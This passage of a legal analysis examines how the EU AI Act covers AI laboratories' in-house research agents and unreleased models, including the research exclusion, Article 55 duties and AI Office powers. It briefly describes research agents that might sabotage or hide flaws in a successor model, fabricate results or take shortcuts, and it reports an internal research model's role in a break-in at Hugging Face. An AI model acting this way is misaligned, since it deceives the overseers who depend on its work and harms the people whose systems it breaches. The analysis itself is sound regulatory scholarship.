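The recital's wording gives a laboratory further support. The integration sentence concerns "the provider" of a general-purpose model, and under Article 3(3) a company becomes a model's provider only by placing it on the market. The sentence also states that the model duties should "continue to apply", which suggests that they applied before integration. On this reading, the sentence only prevents a company that sells a model from arguing that its duties end once the model is part of a system. But if the sentence concerned only models already on the market, it would not need to add that they should be considered placed on the market.

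If the recital cannot create duties for models, as this objection holds, it also cannot remove duties that the articles impose. A laboratory that already sells a model could not rely on the internal-process sentence alone to avoid its duties as that model's provider.

Pistillo also argues that if internal general-purpose models were outside the Act along with the systems built on them, the Act would cover in-house systems that use less capable models while leaving out those that use more capable ones. An internal tool built on AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, could then face rules that did not apply to a coding agent built on Gemini. Pistillo adds that internal models are often a company's most capable, and cites METR's finding that they were on average about two months ahead of public models.

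Nothing in Article 2(1)(a) excludes a system from the Act merely because the model it is built on is excluded, though his argument assumes otherwise. A research agent that a laboratory has put into service is covered whatever model it contains, which makes the comparison with AlphaFold much weaker.

There would still be a gap in the model duties, because a laboratory could use a highly capable model every day without owing them, while a competitor that sold a weaker model might owe them. Pistillo acknowledges that this might be consistent with the scheme of the Act, since Van Eecke and Regenhardt, two legal commentators, describe the duties for general-purpose models as a "light" version of those for systems. For most research agents, however, the system duties are the lighter ones. The gap is a good reason to amend the Act, or to resolve a real ambiguity in favour of coverage, but it does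 not justify reading words into an article that are not there.

The laboratory has the better argument on the articles alone. The Commission has a defensible reply based on Recital 97, because the definition of making available includes supply for "use" as well as distribution, and "use" is broad enough to need interpretation. A court might accept that interpretation but would probably hesitate to uphold a fine that depended on it.

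The European Commission intends to base its enforcement on its guidelines, but it has not yet publicly tested whether an unreleased model counts as placed on the market. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 29 August 2026. One group of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models once they are on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The reported topics do not include the status of unreleased models.

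### Models used only outside the Union

A laboratory in California could use an unreleased model only in the United States and sell its successor in Europe. To count as placed on the market under Article 3(9), a model must be made available "on the Union market", and Pistillo considers it unclear how courts will interpret that phrase.

The Commission cannot rely on the integration sentence in recital 97 if nobody uses the agents in the Union, because the laboratory has then not put them into service there. Sending code the agents wrote to engineers in Dublin does not change this. It can bring the agents under Article 2(1)(c), but that provision applies only to systems, and recital 97 does not treat use of a system's output as placing the model on the market.

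The example about internal processes is less clear. Orrick describes every example in the final guidelines as tied to the Union market, but this one does not mention that market. Its closing phrase, "in the Union", may refer only to the people whose rights are affected. That reading cannot be right, because it would mean an American company could place a model on the Union market by using it in Texas to serve customers in Brazil. The European Commission states that the examples must be interpreted in line with the Act's definitions, so the process must have some connection to the Union market.

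Article 3(10) requires a supply of the model itself, and customers in Madrid who buy the successor receive a different model. The sale could be a sufficient connection if the test concerned only where the product goes. The argument that the American model has been placed on the Union market is somewhat stronger if that model checks European customers' prompts as they arrive, because it then helps to deliver a service in the Union. Its use on the Union market would still be indirect.

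The guidelines include a separate rule for models that enter the Union as part of another product. If one company supplies a model outside the Union and another builds it into a system that it markets or puts into service in the Union, the model counts as placed on the Union market at that point. The first company is the model's provider unless it has clearly excluded distribution and use in the Union. The European Commission says it aims to ensure that all general-purpose models "used in the Union" comply. A successor model does not normally contain the older model that helped to build it, so the older model would not count as placed on the Union market under this rule.

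### Cases B and C

In Case B, where the laboratory releases its new model after five months of internal use, the exception in Article 3(63) clearly covers the model during training and the initial trial. If staff in the Union then rely on the agents for daily work, the model would count as placed on the market at that point under the integration sentence, months before any customer could use it. The laboratory would reply that it was still using the model for development before marketing, and that the exception allows this.

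The dispute in Case B concerns only the period before release, because release places the model on the market under either reading. The laboratory could not extend the exception by replacing the model with a new snapshot every few weeks. The European Commission treats the stages of a model's development as the same model, so if internal use had already placed it on the market, a later snapshot would not return it to the research phase.

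In Case C, the laboratory never releases the model, so the choice of reading can determine whether the model duties ever apply. If staff in the Union use the agents, the Commission could treat the model as placed on the market because it is integrated into them. It could add that building successors is essential to the laboratory's business and that the exemption for internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk anyway. The laboratory would answer that it has supplied the model to nobody and that a recital cannot make its own use count as placing the model on the market. Its position would be weaker if the model also helped run a product that customers in the Union already used.

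How the laboratory makes the successor may also matter. In distillation, developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The European Commission mentions distillation as one reason it is hard to decide whether two models are distinct, and it takes a broad view of what counts as the same model. If the laboratory sold a distilled version of its in-house model, the Commission might conclude that the laboratory had placed the in-house model on the market too.

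That conclusion would be much harder to reach if the successor had its own large pre-training run. The AI Office's 2025 consultation document treated such a run as the start of a distinct model, and the final guidelines still treat it as the start of a model's lifecycle. The two would not count as the same model just because the in-house model wrote the successor's training code. If the laboratory also kept the agents and their users outside the Union, the current text would give the Commission little basis for treating the in-house model as placed on the market there, even if European customers bought every successor.

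## What the Act requires of AI-driven research that it covers

A laboratory may have few duties for a research agent that the Act covers, because most duties for AI systems apply only to high-risk uses, and AI research is not one of them. The heavier duties concern the general-purpose model inside the agent, if the Act covers that model, and they extend to risks that arise during development.

### Why research agents are rarely high-risk

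Human oversight, the duty that seems most relevant to AI-driven research, usually does not apply to it. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Starting a training run at night with nobody watching does not by itself make an agent high-risk, so the laboratory does not breach Article 14 by allowing it. The Act's rules for AI systems also do not require the laboratory to manage the agent's risks, keep logs or report serious incidents, because those duties cover only high-risk systems.

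Article 7 allows the Commission to add uses to Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, but only within areas already on the list, such as employment or education. Adding AI research would take new legislation.

Agents that help run a laboratory's data centres are a possible exception, because Annex III includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure. Under the European Union's 2026 amendment, however, a system that only optimises performance or automates tasks is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that schedules training runs to keep chips busy would not qualify, but one that controls the cooling might if a fault could start a fire.

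### Agents that assign work to staff or rate them

An agent is more likely to become high-risk by managing people. Annex III covers systems intended to make decisions about promotion or dismissal, to "allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics", or to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour.

An agent that gives the hardest software faults to engineers whose past code needed the fewest corrections probably fits this description, because it allocates work according to individual behaviour. An agent that gives the next fault to whichever engineer is free does not. An agent that looks for errors in a program is evaluating the program, but it is also evaluating the engineers if it compiles each one's error rate for a manager.

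Laboratories have a practical reason to use agents this way. Human review of AI-written code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and software could distribute the work more efficiently by using each reviewer's record.

A provider can avoid the high-risk label if its system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must then document its reasons and register the system, a procedure that the European Union simplified in 2026. The exception never applies to systems that profile people, and under EU data-protection law profiling includes automated evaluation of a person's performance at work. An agent that rates staff would therefore almost always be high-risk.

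From 2 December 2027, Article 14 would apply to such an agent, and the laboratory would have to inform the affected workers and their representatives before using it. An agent already in service by then would come under the high-risk duties only if its design changed significantly afterwards. A laboratory that keeps rebuilding its agents would soon lose that exception.

Even then, Article 14 would do little to control the research. Oversight under the article protects health, safety and fundamental rights, and this agent is high-risk because it could treat staff unfairly. A supervisor would check whether managers can overrule the agent's ratings, but would have less reason to ask who approves its changes to training code. The laboratory could also move the staffing function into a separate program, which would leave the research agent outside the high-risk rules.

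### What an ordinary research agent still owes

The bans in Article 5 apply to every AI system that the Act covers. From 2 December 2026, they also cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider can breach this ban without intending such output if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

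This could affect a laboratory that gives its staff an internal version of a model that lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests. If that version can generate realistic images, the laboratory would need other safeguards before putting it into service. The recitals of the EU's amendment mention filters and usage restrictions, among others. An agent that produces only text and code is unlikely to raise the problem.

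Article 50 requires providers of systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way. The article has no general exception for in-house use, so on a literal reading it covers an agent's experiment reports and perhaps its code. The amendment gives providers of systems "placed on the market before 2 August 2026" until 2 December 2026 to comply. As worded, this extension does not cover an agent that a laboratory had put into service but not placed on the market, although the omission may be an oversight.

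All providers and deployers of AI systems must support AI literacy among their staff, whatever the system's risk level. Article 4 originally required them to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since July 2026, it has required only measures "to support the development of AI literacy", suited to the staff's knowledge and the system's use. The European Union also added that no employer has to guarantee any particular level of literacy.

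An AI laboratory should find the duty in Article 4 easy to satisfy, since its engineers know more about the technology than almost anyone. The duty could still help somewhat if the laboratory took it to include training people to recognise when an agent has fabricated a result or taken a shortcut, but Article 4 does not specify what the training must contain.

The same amendment made breaches of these minor duties more expensive for laboratories. The AI Office can now fine a company that builds an AI system on its own general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for infringing "any applicable provision" of the Act. Those provisions appear to include the literacy duty, which the Act's general list of fines leaves out.

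### The threshold for systemic risk

The rules for general-purpose models apply to a research agent's underlying model only if the laboratory has placed that model on the market, and it is disputed whether an unreleased model can meet this condition. All providers of covered models must prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also address that risk.

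The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A common way to estimate the number of operations is to multiply six by the number of parameters (the values a model learns) and by the number of tokens (roughly, word fragments) in the training data. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, the result is 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 10²⁵.

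A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission under Article 52, and can argue in the notification that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. According to the Commission's FAQ, the provider's duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold, even while the Commission considers this argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end only when the provider learns of the decision.

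The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. This could matter for AI-driven research if agents found ways to train a very capable model with much less computation.

Under recital 111, a model's training computation also includes computation used for methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as generating synthetic data. The computation that a laboratory's agents use to write training text for a successor therefore counts towards the successor's total. It is less clear whether the computation they use to write the training code counts. The recital's general wording could include it, but its examples all concern the training process itself. The answer will rarely affect the largest models, which cross the threshold anyway.

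### The four duties in Article 55

Article 55 gives providers of models with systemic risk four additional duties:

- **Evaluation.** They must test the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour.
- **Risk assessment and reduction.** They must assess and reduce systemic risks at Union level, including those that may stem from the model's development, release or use.
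- **Incident reporting.** They must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
- **Cybersecurity.** They must protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

In Case A, where research agents run on a model that the laboratory already sells in the Union, these duties require the assessment to cover in-house research. Article 55 covers risks from the model's "use" without limiting this to use by customers. The laboratory therefore has to consider what could go wrong when thousands of copies of the model work on its own software, even though the rules for systems impose almost no requirements on the agents.

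The Act defines systemic risk as one that has a significant impact on the Union market and can spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's developer to the companies and people who use it. The laboratory could object that in-house research poses no risk "at Union level", and a failed experiment would not meet the definition. But if agents introduced a hidden flaw into a successor model's training and nobody noticed, the flaw would reach every customer in the Union who used the successor.

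### When a successor counts as a new model

How often a laboratory must notify and assess depends on what counts as one model. The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pre-training run. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* says that once a model qualifies as general-purpose, duties that cover the whole lifecycle apply from that point. The law firm Freshfields links this to recitals 114 and 115, under which providers of models with systemic risk should assess risks and maintain cybersecurity throughout the lifecycle.

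Further training by the same company does not create a new model. A laboratory whose agents spend a year improving an existing model therefore has to keep its documentation and risk assessment up to date, but does not have to notify the Commission again. If the agents instead prepare a new large pre-training run, the result is a new model, according to Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025).

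A different rule applies to outside companies. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third as much computation as the original training. If the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, another company that used 1.5 × 10²⁵ to modify the model would be the provider of a new one. The original developer could use the same amount on further training and still have the same model.

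Treating the original developer this way can postpone its duties. Clifford Chance thinks a provider can argue that a model already on the market before August 2025 still has until August 2027 to comply, even if the provider modifies it. If so, a laboratory's agents could keep improving such a model until August 2027 without the duties applying to it, provided there was no new large pre-training run. The Commission had considered applying the one-third test to original developers too, which would have limited this advantage.

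### How the Code of Practice treats AI-driven research

Article 55 does not specify how often providers must test a model or how much risk is too much. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice supplies much of this detail for companies that sign it. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and reports that Meta has not signed. A provider that does not follow the Code must show that it has other adequate means of complying with the Act.

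Under the Code, signatories assess risks throughout a model's lifecycle. They run lighter evaluations at points they define in advance, such as a certain amount of training or an increase in the number of users, and a full assessment at least before release. In Case B, where agents run on a new model for five months before its release, giving the whole research organisation access could therefore trigger an evaluation long before any customer used the model.

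**Automated research as a source of risk.** Appendix 1.3 lists capabilities, tendencies and circumstances that can give rise to systemic risk, including, as Pistillo notes, the ability to automate AI research and development. The Code treats this ability as something that can cause or worsen other risks rather than as a systemic risk in itself. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* reports that the Commission's list of large-scale harms includes loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents.

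Loss of control is the risk most closely connected with automated research, because agents that design a successor's training could change its behaviour in ways that people do not detect. A signatory whose model is good at AI research therefore has to consider how this ability affects its risk analysis. But the Code does not set a level of automation at which the research must stop.

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with a model's development, release or use only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must first reduce the risks and assess them again. This is the closest the Code comes to a power to stop AI-driven research. If a laboratory concluded that its agents were too likely to sabotage a successor model, it could not keep using them while it looked for a solution.

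The weakness of Measure 4.2 is that signatories define for themselves what counts as acceptable. They must explain their criteria to the AI Office, which can challenge them, but two laboratories with equally capable agents could set quite different limits. A company under competitive pressure has an incentive to set its limit just above what its current model can do.

Signatories send the AI Office a Model Report, normally by the time they release the model. Under Measure 7.1, the report describes how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Under Measure 7.3, it outlines how the company plans to develop the model further over the following six months, including with the help of other AI.

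In Case A, the AI Office should learn from these measures that the laboratory's commercial model also does research, and roughly what the company will do next. In Case C, where the laboratory keeps a model permanently in-house, no release triggers a report on that model. The AI Office might still learn of it when the laboratory reports on a successor. That report must describe how the successor was developed, and an honest description would almost have to mention a model that wrote most of the training code.

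### Do duties before release contradict Article 2(8)?

If the lifecycle duties start with pre-training, they cover the same period as the development exclusion in Article 2(8), so the Act would regulate activity that it also excludes.

Most of the conflict disappears if the duties arise on release but require earlier preparation. A laboratory that releases a model in June must have assessed its risks by then, and some of the evidence can come only from tests during training. On this reading, a laboratory that abandoned the model in May would have none of these duties, even though it had trained the model. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* quotes a passage of the guidelines that fits this reading, because the passage describes documentation that providers draw up "for each model placed on the market".

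On this reading, the Commission could fine the laboratory for releasing a model without an adequate assessment. It could less easily fine the laboratory for a danger that existed only during training and was removed by release, because that fine would punish the development activity itself, which Article 2(8) excludes from the Act.

The duty to notify is harder to explain this way, because it can arise before training begins. The European Commission's FAQ refers to notification of models with systemic risk "to be placed on the EU market", which suggests that the duty depends on a planned release. If so, the laboratory in Case C, which never intends to release its model, would have nothing to notify unless its own use counted as placing the model on the market.

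Article 52 can also be read as a specific rule that takes priority over the general exclusion in Article 2(8). Notification requires a company to give the Commission information but does not restrict its research, so an early duty to notify is easier to reconcile with the exclusion's aim of leaving researchers free to develop and test.

Cybersecurity is the hardest of the four duties to reconcile with the exclusion. The Commission has good practical reasons to want the duty to start with pre-training, since a thief can steal a model during training and protection that started only on release would come too late. The text's support for an enforceable duty at that stage is less clear. The recitals that Freshfields cites support protection throughout the lifecycle, but a recital cannot override Article 2(8).

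Companies that sign the Code can agree to more than the Act requires, so Measure 4.2 can cover development without contradicting Article 2(8). But failing to follow the Code does not in itself breach the Act. If a signatory continued a risky training run and then scrapped the model, the Commission could question its commitment to the Code but would have little basis for fining it.

### What the AI Office can investigate and punish

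To enforce the duties for general-purpose models, the Commission can request documents and information from providers under Article 91. If these are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, using a programming interface or the source code. Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Mondaq, the fines also apply to companies that ignore a request, answer it inaccurately or obstruct an evaluation.

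Article 93 also allows the Commission to restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn from the market, but that would not stop a laboratory from using the model in its own research. The power to require the provider to reduce a risk is more useful for in-house use. The Commission can use it only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk at Union level.

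The AI Office has stronger investigative powers over research agents than over the models they are built on. Under the amended Article 75, the Office alone supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, including many research agents. Its authority extends to deployers in the same corporate group, such as an Irish subsidiary whose engineers use an American parent's agents.

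For these systems, the Office can enter business premises in the Union, copy records and question staff. It can also order a company to give access to its AI systems, explain them or preserve data. Periodic penalties for refusing an inspection can reach 5% of average daily turnover per day. The Office can use many of its powers before it opens a formal investigation, which requires reasonable grounds for suspicion.

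The Office therefore has broad powers to investigate research agents, but their providers have few duties for it to enforce. An inspection could still be valuable, because the Office may use what it learns for any purpose under the Act. For example, evidence that staff in Dublin relied on an unreleased model every day could help the Commission argue that the laboratory had placed that model on the market.

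The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers in August 2026, but reports differ on the date. Mondaq gives 29 August, while Mätzler gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The earlier date seems more likely because Mätzler's firm represents providers of general-purpose models and 29 August was a Saturday.

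According to Mätzler, each request was titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. For AI systems under the Office's supervision, a company may decline to answer a "simple request". Model providers probably cannot decline these requests despite the title, because Mondaq describes requests to model providers as legally binding. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president responsible for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

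It is uncertain how much the Office can do with these powers. A Commission official told Soares that the Office had 145 staff, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed adding 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk, wants the Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

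In-house research is especially hard to supervise because outsiders cannot see it. The Office has opened a whistleblower tool. This may be more useful than a general request for documents, since a laboratory's own staff are most likely to know about agent behaviour the company has not reported.

### The Hugging Face incident

Andrš quotes OpenAI as saying that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. What the AI Office could demand from OpenAI depends on whether the Act covers that model.

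If OpenAI's internal use of the model counts as placing it on the market, and the model carries systemic risk, Article 55 applies in full. The AI Office could ask for the risk assessment, evaluation results, security measures and records of the incident. It could then evaluate the model itself and, if the evaluation raised serious concern, require OpenAI to change how it used the model in research.

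OpenAI might still dispute that it had to report the break-in. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. An intrusion does not automatically meet that definition, although exposing Europeans' personal data could. The Code is more specific and gives signatories, including OpenAI, five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models.

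Soares describes an agent that ran on two OpenAI models. If the research model was never on the market but the other model was already available in the Union, OpenAI had duties as that model's provider, and the Office could ask what part that model played in the intrusion. OpenAI could hardly answer fully without describing the research model too.

The Office could also investigate the agent as an AI system if it had some connection with the Union, such as use by OpenAI's staff there. If OpenAI was only testing the agent, it could rely on Article 2(8), and the Office would have to argue that the test took place in real-world conditions. Even if the Office succeeded, the agent probably was not high-risk, in which case the rules for AI systems did not require anyone to supervise it or report the incident.

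Timing also limits any penalty. The model duties already applied in July, but the Commission's power to impose fines under Article 101 did not take effect until 2 August, so OpenAI could challenge a fine for the intrusion itself as retroactive. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found a breach that continued after that date, such as inadequate security or a required report that OpenAI had not made.

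The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained at the end of July that "Europe's response to it has been silence", as Soares reported. The requests for information followed in August, but Mondaq's account does not connect them with Hugging Face.

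## Whether continuous research can stay excluded for good

A laboratory that is always developing its next model could argue that the Act never applies to its research agents. The argument has four steps:

1. Research on an unreleased model falls outside the Act.
2. When agents write code and run experiments for such a model, their work is part of that research.
3. A laboratory always starts work on its next model before it releases the last one.
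4. The agents are therefore always working on an unreleased model, so the Act never covers their work.

Continuous research could stay excluded without any secrecy or bad faith by the laboratory, which can release every model it builds and meet its duties for each one. Article 2(8), the development exclusion, has no time limit and no test of purpose, so the laboratory does not have to present commercial work as science. Anyone who rejects this conclusion also has to explain when the excluded research ends, which is difficult because laboratories develop models continuously.

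### One excluded period per model

The exclusion applies to one system or model at a time. Under recital 25, as reproduced by AI Act Explorer, it likewise ends when "those systems and models" reach the market or go into service. Laboratories generally start the next model before releasing the last, so a laboratory can have an unreleased model on every day of the year without any single model staying unreleased all year.

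The first step of the argument is also weaker for agents than for models. An agent is a system, so its exclusion can end when staff start relying on it, long before it is released to customers.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which can mean two things. It may mean only that the code the agents write is part of developing the successor, which is true but does not put the agents outside the Act. Or it may mean that running the agents is excluded because they serve an excluded activity. This stronger reading conflates the object of research with the instrument that carries it out. If it were right, the argument would nearly succeed even though each excluded period expires, because the agents' work on one successor would be excluded until its release, and by then they would be working on the next.

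Even the stronger version does not justify the word "never", because agents also improve models that customers already use, and in the Commission's view such improvements do not create a new model. If coverage depended on the agent's current task, an agent that fine-tuned a released model in the morning and wrote training code for its successor in the afternoon would come under the Act only in the morning. Duties such as marking output or training staff cannot sensibly start and stop like that, which is a practical reason to ask whether the agent is in service, not what it is doing at a given hour.

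A laboratory would be worse off if it stopped building separate generations and kept training one model, releasing improved versions as it went. On the same view, a new model requires a new large pre-training run, so after the first release the laboratory could not claim another excluded period for its only model.

### An eighteen-month timeline

Suppose a laboratory with engineers in San Francisco and Dublin builds two general-purpose models, Alder and Birch. It starts training Alder in month 1. In month 5, twenty engineers try out agents that run on Alder and throw away the output. In month 7, the laboratory opens these agents to all its researchers, who use them to prepare Birch. The laboratory starts training Birch in month 9 and releases Alder in the Union in month 12. It tries out Birch agents in month 13, opens them to all its researchers in month 15 and releases Birch in month 18.

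The Act's coverage at each date depends on which of three readings a court adopts. On the release-only reading, nothing the laboratory does for itself brings a system or model under the Act. On the system reading, wide internal use puts the agents into service but leaves the model outside the Act until it is released. On the system-and-model reading, putting the agents into service also counts as placing their underlying model on the market.

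The table assumes that the agents do not qualify for the scientific-research exclusion in Article 2(6), and that helping to build a successor does not by itself exclude them from the Act. It omits customer products, which the Act covers from release under every reading, and the possible early duty to notify the Commission about a model.

| Month | Event | Covered if only release counts | Covered if internal use brings in the system | Covered if internal use brings in the model too |
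|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alder's training starts | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 5 | First internal use of Alder agents, as a trial | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 7 | Wide internal use of Alder agents | Nothing | Alder agents | Alder agents, Alder |
| 9 | Birch's training starts | Nothing | Alder agents | Alder agents, Alder |
| 12 | Alder's release | Alder | Alder agents, Alder | Alder agents, Alder |
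| 13 | First internal use of Birch agents, as a trial | Alder | Alder agents, Alder | Alder agents, Alder |
| 15 | Wide internal use of Birch agents | Alder | Both sets of agents, Alder | Both sets of agents, both models |
| 18 | Birch's release | Alder, Birch | Both sets of agents, both models | Both sets of agents, both models |

On the system reading, the Act covers at least one set of agents at all times from month 7, even though the laboratory has an unreleased model in development for almost the whole period. Overlapping generations therefore have the opposite effect to the one the permanence argument predicts.

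The choice between the system reading and the system-and-model reading affects Alder for five months and Birch for three. These may be the months that matter most, because the laboratory is relying on its most capable model before anyone outside has had a chance to examine it.

The release-only reading comes closest to supporting permanent exclusion. Under it, the in-house agents remain excluded even after Alder's release, because customers receive a different system. But from month 12 to month 15 the agents run mainly on Alder, which is by then a covered model, and the laboratory's risk assessment for Alder must take their work into account.

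The laboratory could close this gap by postponing Alder's release until Birch agents were ready to take over in month 15. If it did the same with every generation, its main research agents would always run on an unreleased model. On the release-only and system readings, the duties for general-purpose models would never apply to that model while it was the laboratory's main researcher. The delay would make no difference on the system-and-model reading. In this timeline, each generation would reach customers three months late, which is a serious disadvantage in a competitive market.

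### Snapshots of a model still in training

Suppose Alder's training continues until month 11. The agents that everyone starts using in month 7 then run on a snapshot, a saved copy of an unfinished model. Anthropic used snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 in this way, and Pistillo also quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 on internal use of "a pre-final version" of the model.

An agent can be in service even if its model is unfinished. The Act's definition of an AI system, as Eduverse reproduces it, includes systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The definition of a "substantial modification" also concerns changes to a system after it reaches the market or goes into service. A laboratory therefore cannot keep an agent outside the Act merely by continuing to train the model.

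On the system reading, the agent is in service from month 7, while training and testing Alder remain excluded until month 12. On the system-and-model reading, wide use of the snapshot places Alder on the market in month 7, so the last four months of training no longer come "prior to" that event. The development exclusion would then end partway through development, and a laboratory could fairly object that this defeats much of its purpose. The change would matter less in practice if, as the Commission holds, some duties already apply throughout a model's lifecycle.

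The laboratory would gain little by calling each snapshot a separate model, even if the Commission dropped its view that they are all one model. If the laboratory gave its staff a new snapshot every fortnight from month 7 to month 11, it would then have placed eight or nine models on the market, each needing its own documentation.

### A model that helps to train itself

When a model helps train itself, the same work is both research on the model and use of it. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a modest example, since it made training more efficient for the models it runs on. Alder might go further by writing programming exercises, attempting them, grading its own answers and learning from the results every night.

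If nothing leaves this loop, the whole process is best treated as training, because Alder's answers and the exercises are used only to change Alder. If self-improvement counted as the system's intended purpose, the system would be put into service on the first night. But any model that generated its own training data would then also be in service almost as soon as training began, and the development exclusion would not protect a method mentioned in recital 111.

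A closed loop could therefore stay excluded for years, but the laboratory would have little reason to keep it closed. Alder's exercises might be good enough for training Birch, or Alder might start rewriting the training software that the whole company uses. Switching Alder off would then interrupt other people's work as well as its own training. A court could find that the agent was in service because of its other work, while the model's continued training remained excluded on the system reading. It would not have to classify every action as training or use.

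The last sentence of Article 2(8) takes "testing in real world conditions" out of the exclusion but does not mention training in those conditions. Read literally, the exclusion might still cover training an agent on live websites, where it sends real messages and makes real purchases, but not a final test of the same agent on the same websites. That would be perverse, because a half-trained agent is more likely to cause harm. Reinforcement learning also measures an agent's performance in order to improve it, so a court could reasonably treat such training as testing too.

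### An agent that is always "under test"

Labelling an agent "under test" is much easier than delaying a release. If the laboratory called its Alder agents a test from month 5 until month 18, and a court accepted the description, the agents would not count as put into service during that time. *Testbed Europe* (2026), a commentary on experimentation under the Act published by the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, argues that calling something a "beta" does not change its legal status. The Act's definitions include free supply and use for one's own purposes, whatever a company calls its product.

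The laboratory can point out that regulatory sandboxes and real-world tests have time limits, while Article 2(8) sets no deadline for tests inside a laboratory, an omission that may well be deliberate. A company that kept an old agent on an isolated machine and ran the same benchmark on it every month for ten years would still be testing it.

The lack of a deadline applies only to tests, not to ordinary work that is also measured. Otherwise, a company that avoided supervision would have more freedom than one that joined a sandbox. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog commentary notes that the sandbox rules also require reports with lessons from the experiments and, where relevant, recommendations for changing the Act. Regulators would get nothing comparable from an endless private test.

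EU law also has a general doctrine against artificial arrangements. In *Emsland-Stärke* (2000), a German company exported potato products to Switzerland, collected EU export subsidies and had the goods brought straight back. The Court of Justice held that such conduct is an abuse if it formally complies with the rules but defeats their purpose, and if the company created the conditions artificially to obtain the advantage. A testing programme could meet this test if it has no research questions and exists only so that productive agents do not count as in service. Intention would be hard to prove if the laboratory really did learn from the agents' daily work. In most cases a court would not need the doctrine, because it could find that the agents were in service.

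### A line of models that never goes on sale

If the laboratory never releases Alder, Birch or any later model in the same line, the entries for months 12 and 18 disappear from the timeline, and the original difference of a few months between the readings becomes permanent. On the release-only reading, the Act never covers the in-house line. On the system reading, it covers the agents from month 7 but never the models. On the system-and-model reading, it covers both the agents and the models from the start of wide internal use.

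The laboratory would still need products to sell. It could sell smaller models, each with its own pre-training run, and keep its larger line of models for research. It would then have duties under the Act for the smaller models but not for the larger models that built them, except under the system-and-model reading.

Adding generations of models between the in-house models and the product might help the laboratory under the Commission's test of whether an internal process is "essential" for providing a product. Suppose Alder helps build Birch, Birch helps build a third model, and the third model builds the product. Alder's connection to the product is then remote, although the third model's is still close. The extra generations would not help against the integration argument from recital 97, because that argument does not depend on what the model is used to produce.

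The system reading therefore gives companies an awkward incentive to keep their most capable models for internal use. The revenue from selling a model will often exceed the cost of complying, but the incentive would matter more if models became more valuable for doing research than as products.

### How a court might choose between the readings

The Court of Justice interprets EU law by looking at a provision's wording, its context and the aims of the rules it belongs to, an approach it set out in *Merck* (1983). Several more specific principles bear on the research exclusions, and they do not all support the same interpretation.

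The Court generally reads exceptions strictly. In *Ryneš* (2014), a Czech homeowner's security camera recorded the public street as well as his own property. EU data-protection law did not apply to "purely personal or household" activities, but the Court read this exclusion narrowly and held that it did not cover the camera. The case is a good comparison because that exclusion, like the AI Act's research exclusion, limited the scope of the law. By analogy, a court would be reluctant to stretch "research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" to include every tool a company uses in its research.

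Strict interpretation has limits, however. In *Football Association Premier League* (2011), the Court strictly interpreted a copyright exception for temporary copies, such as those a television decoder makes in its memory, but in a way that preserved the exception's effect and allowed new technology to develop. A court should therefore leave laboratories enough room for genuine trials, including those in which an agent handles realistic tasks.

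The principle that exceptions are read narrowly also does little to decide between the system reading and the system-and-model reading. That dispute is mainly about the meaning of "placing on the market", which is a condition for the Act to apply to a model at all. The principle does not imply that such conditions should be read broadly. It could support a narrow reading of "used for research" in Article 3(63), but even if an unreleased model lost that exception, its provider would have no duties until the model was placed on the market.

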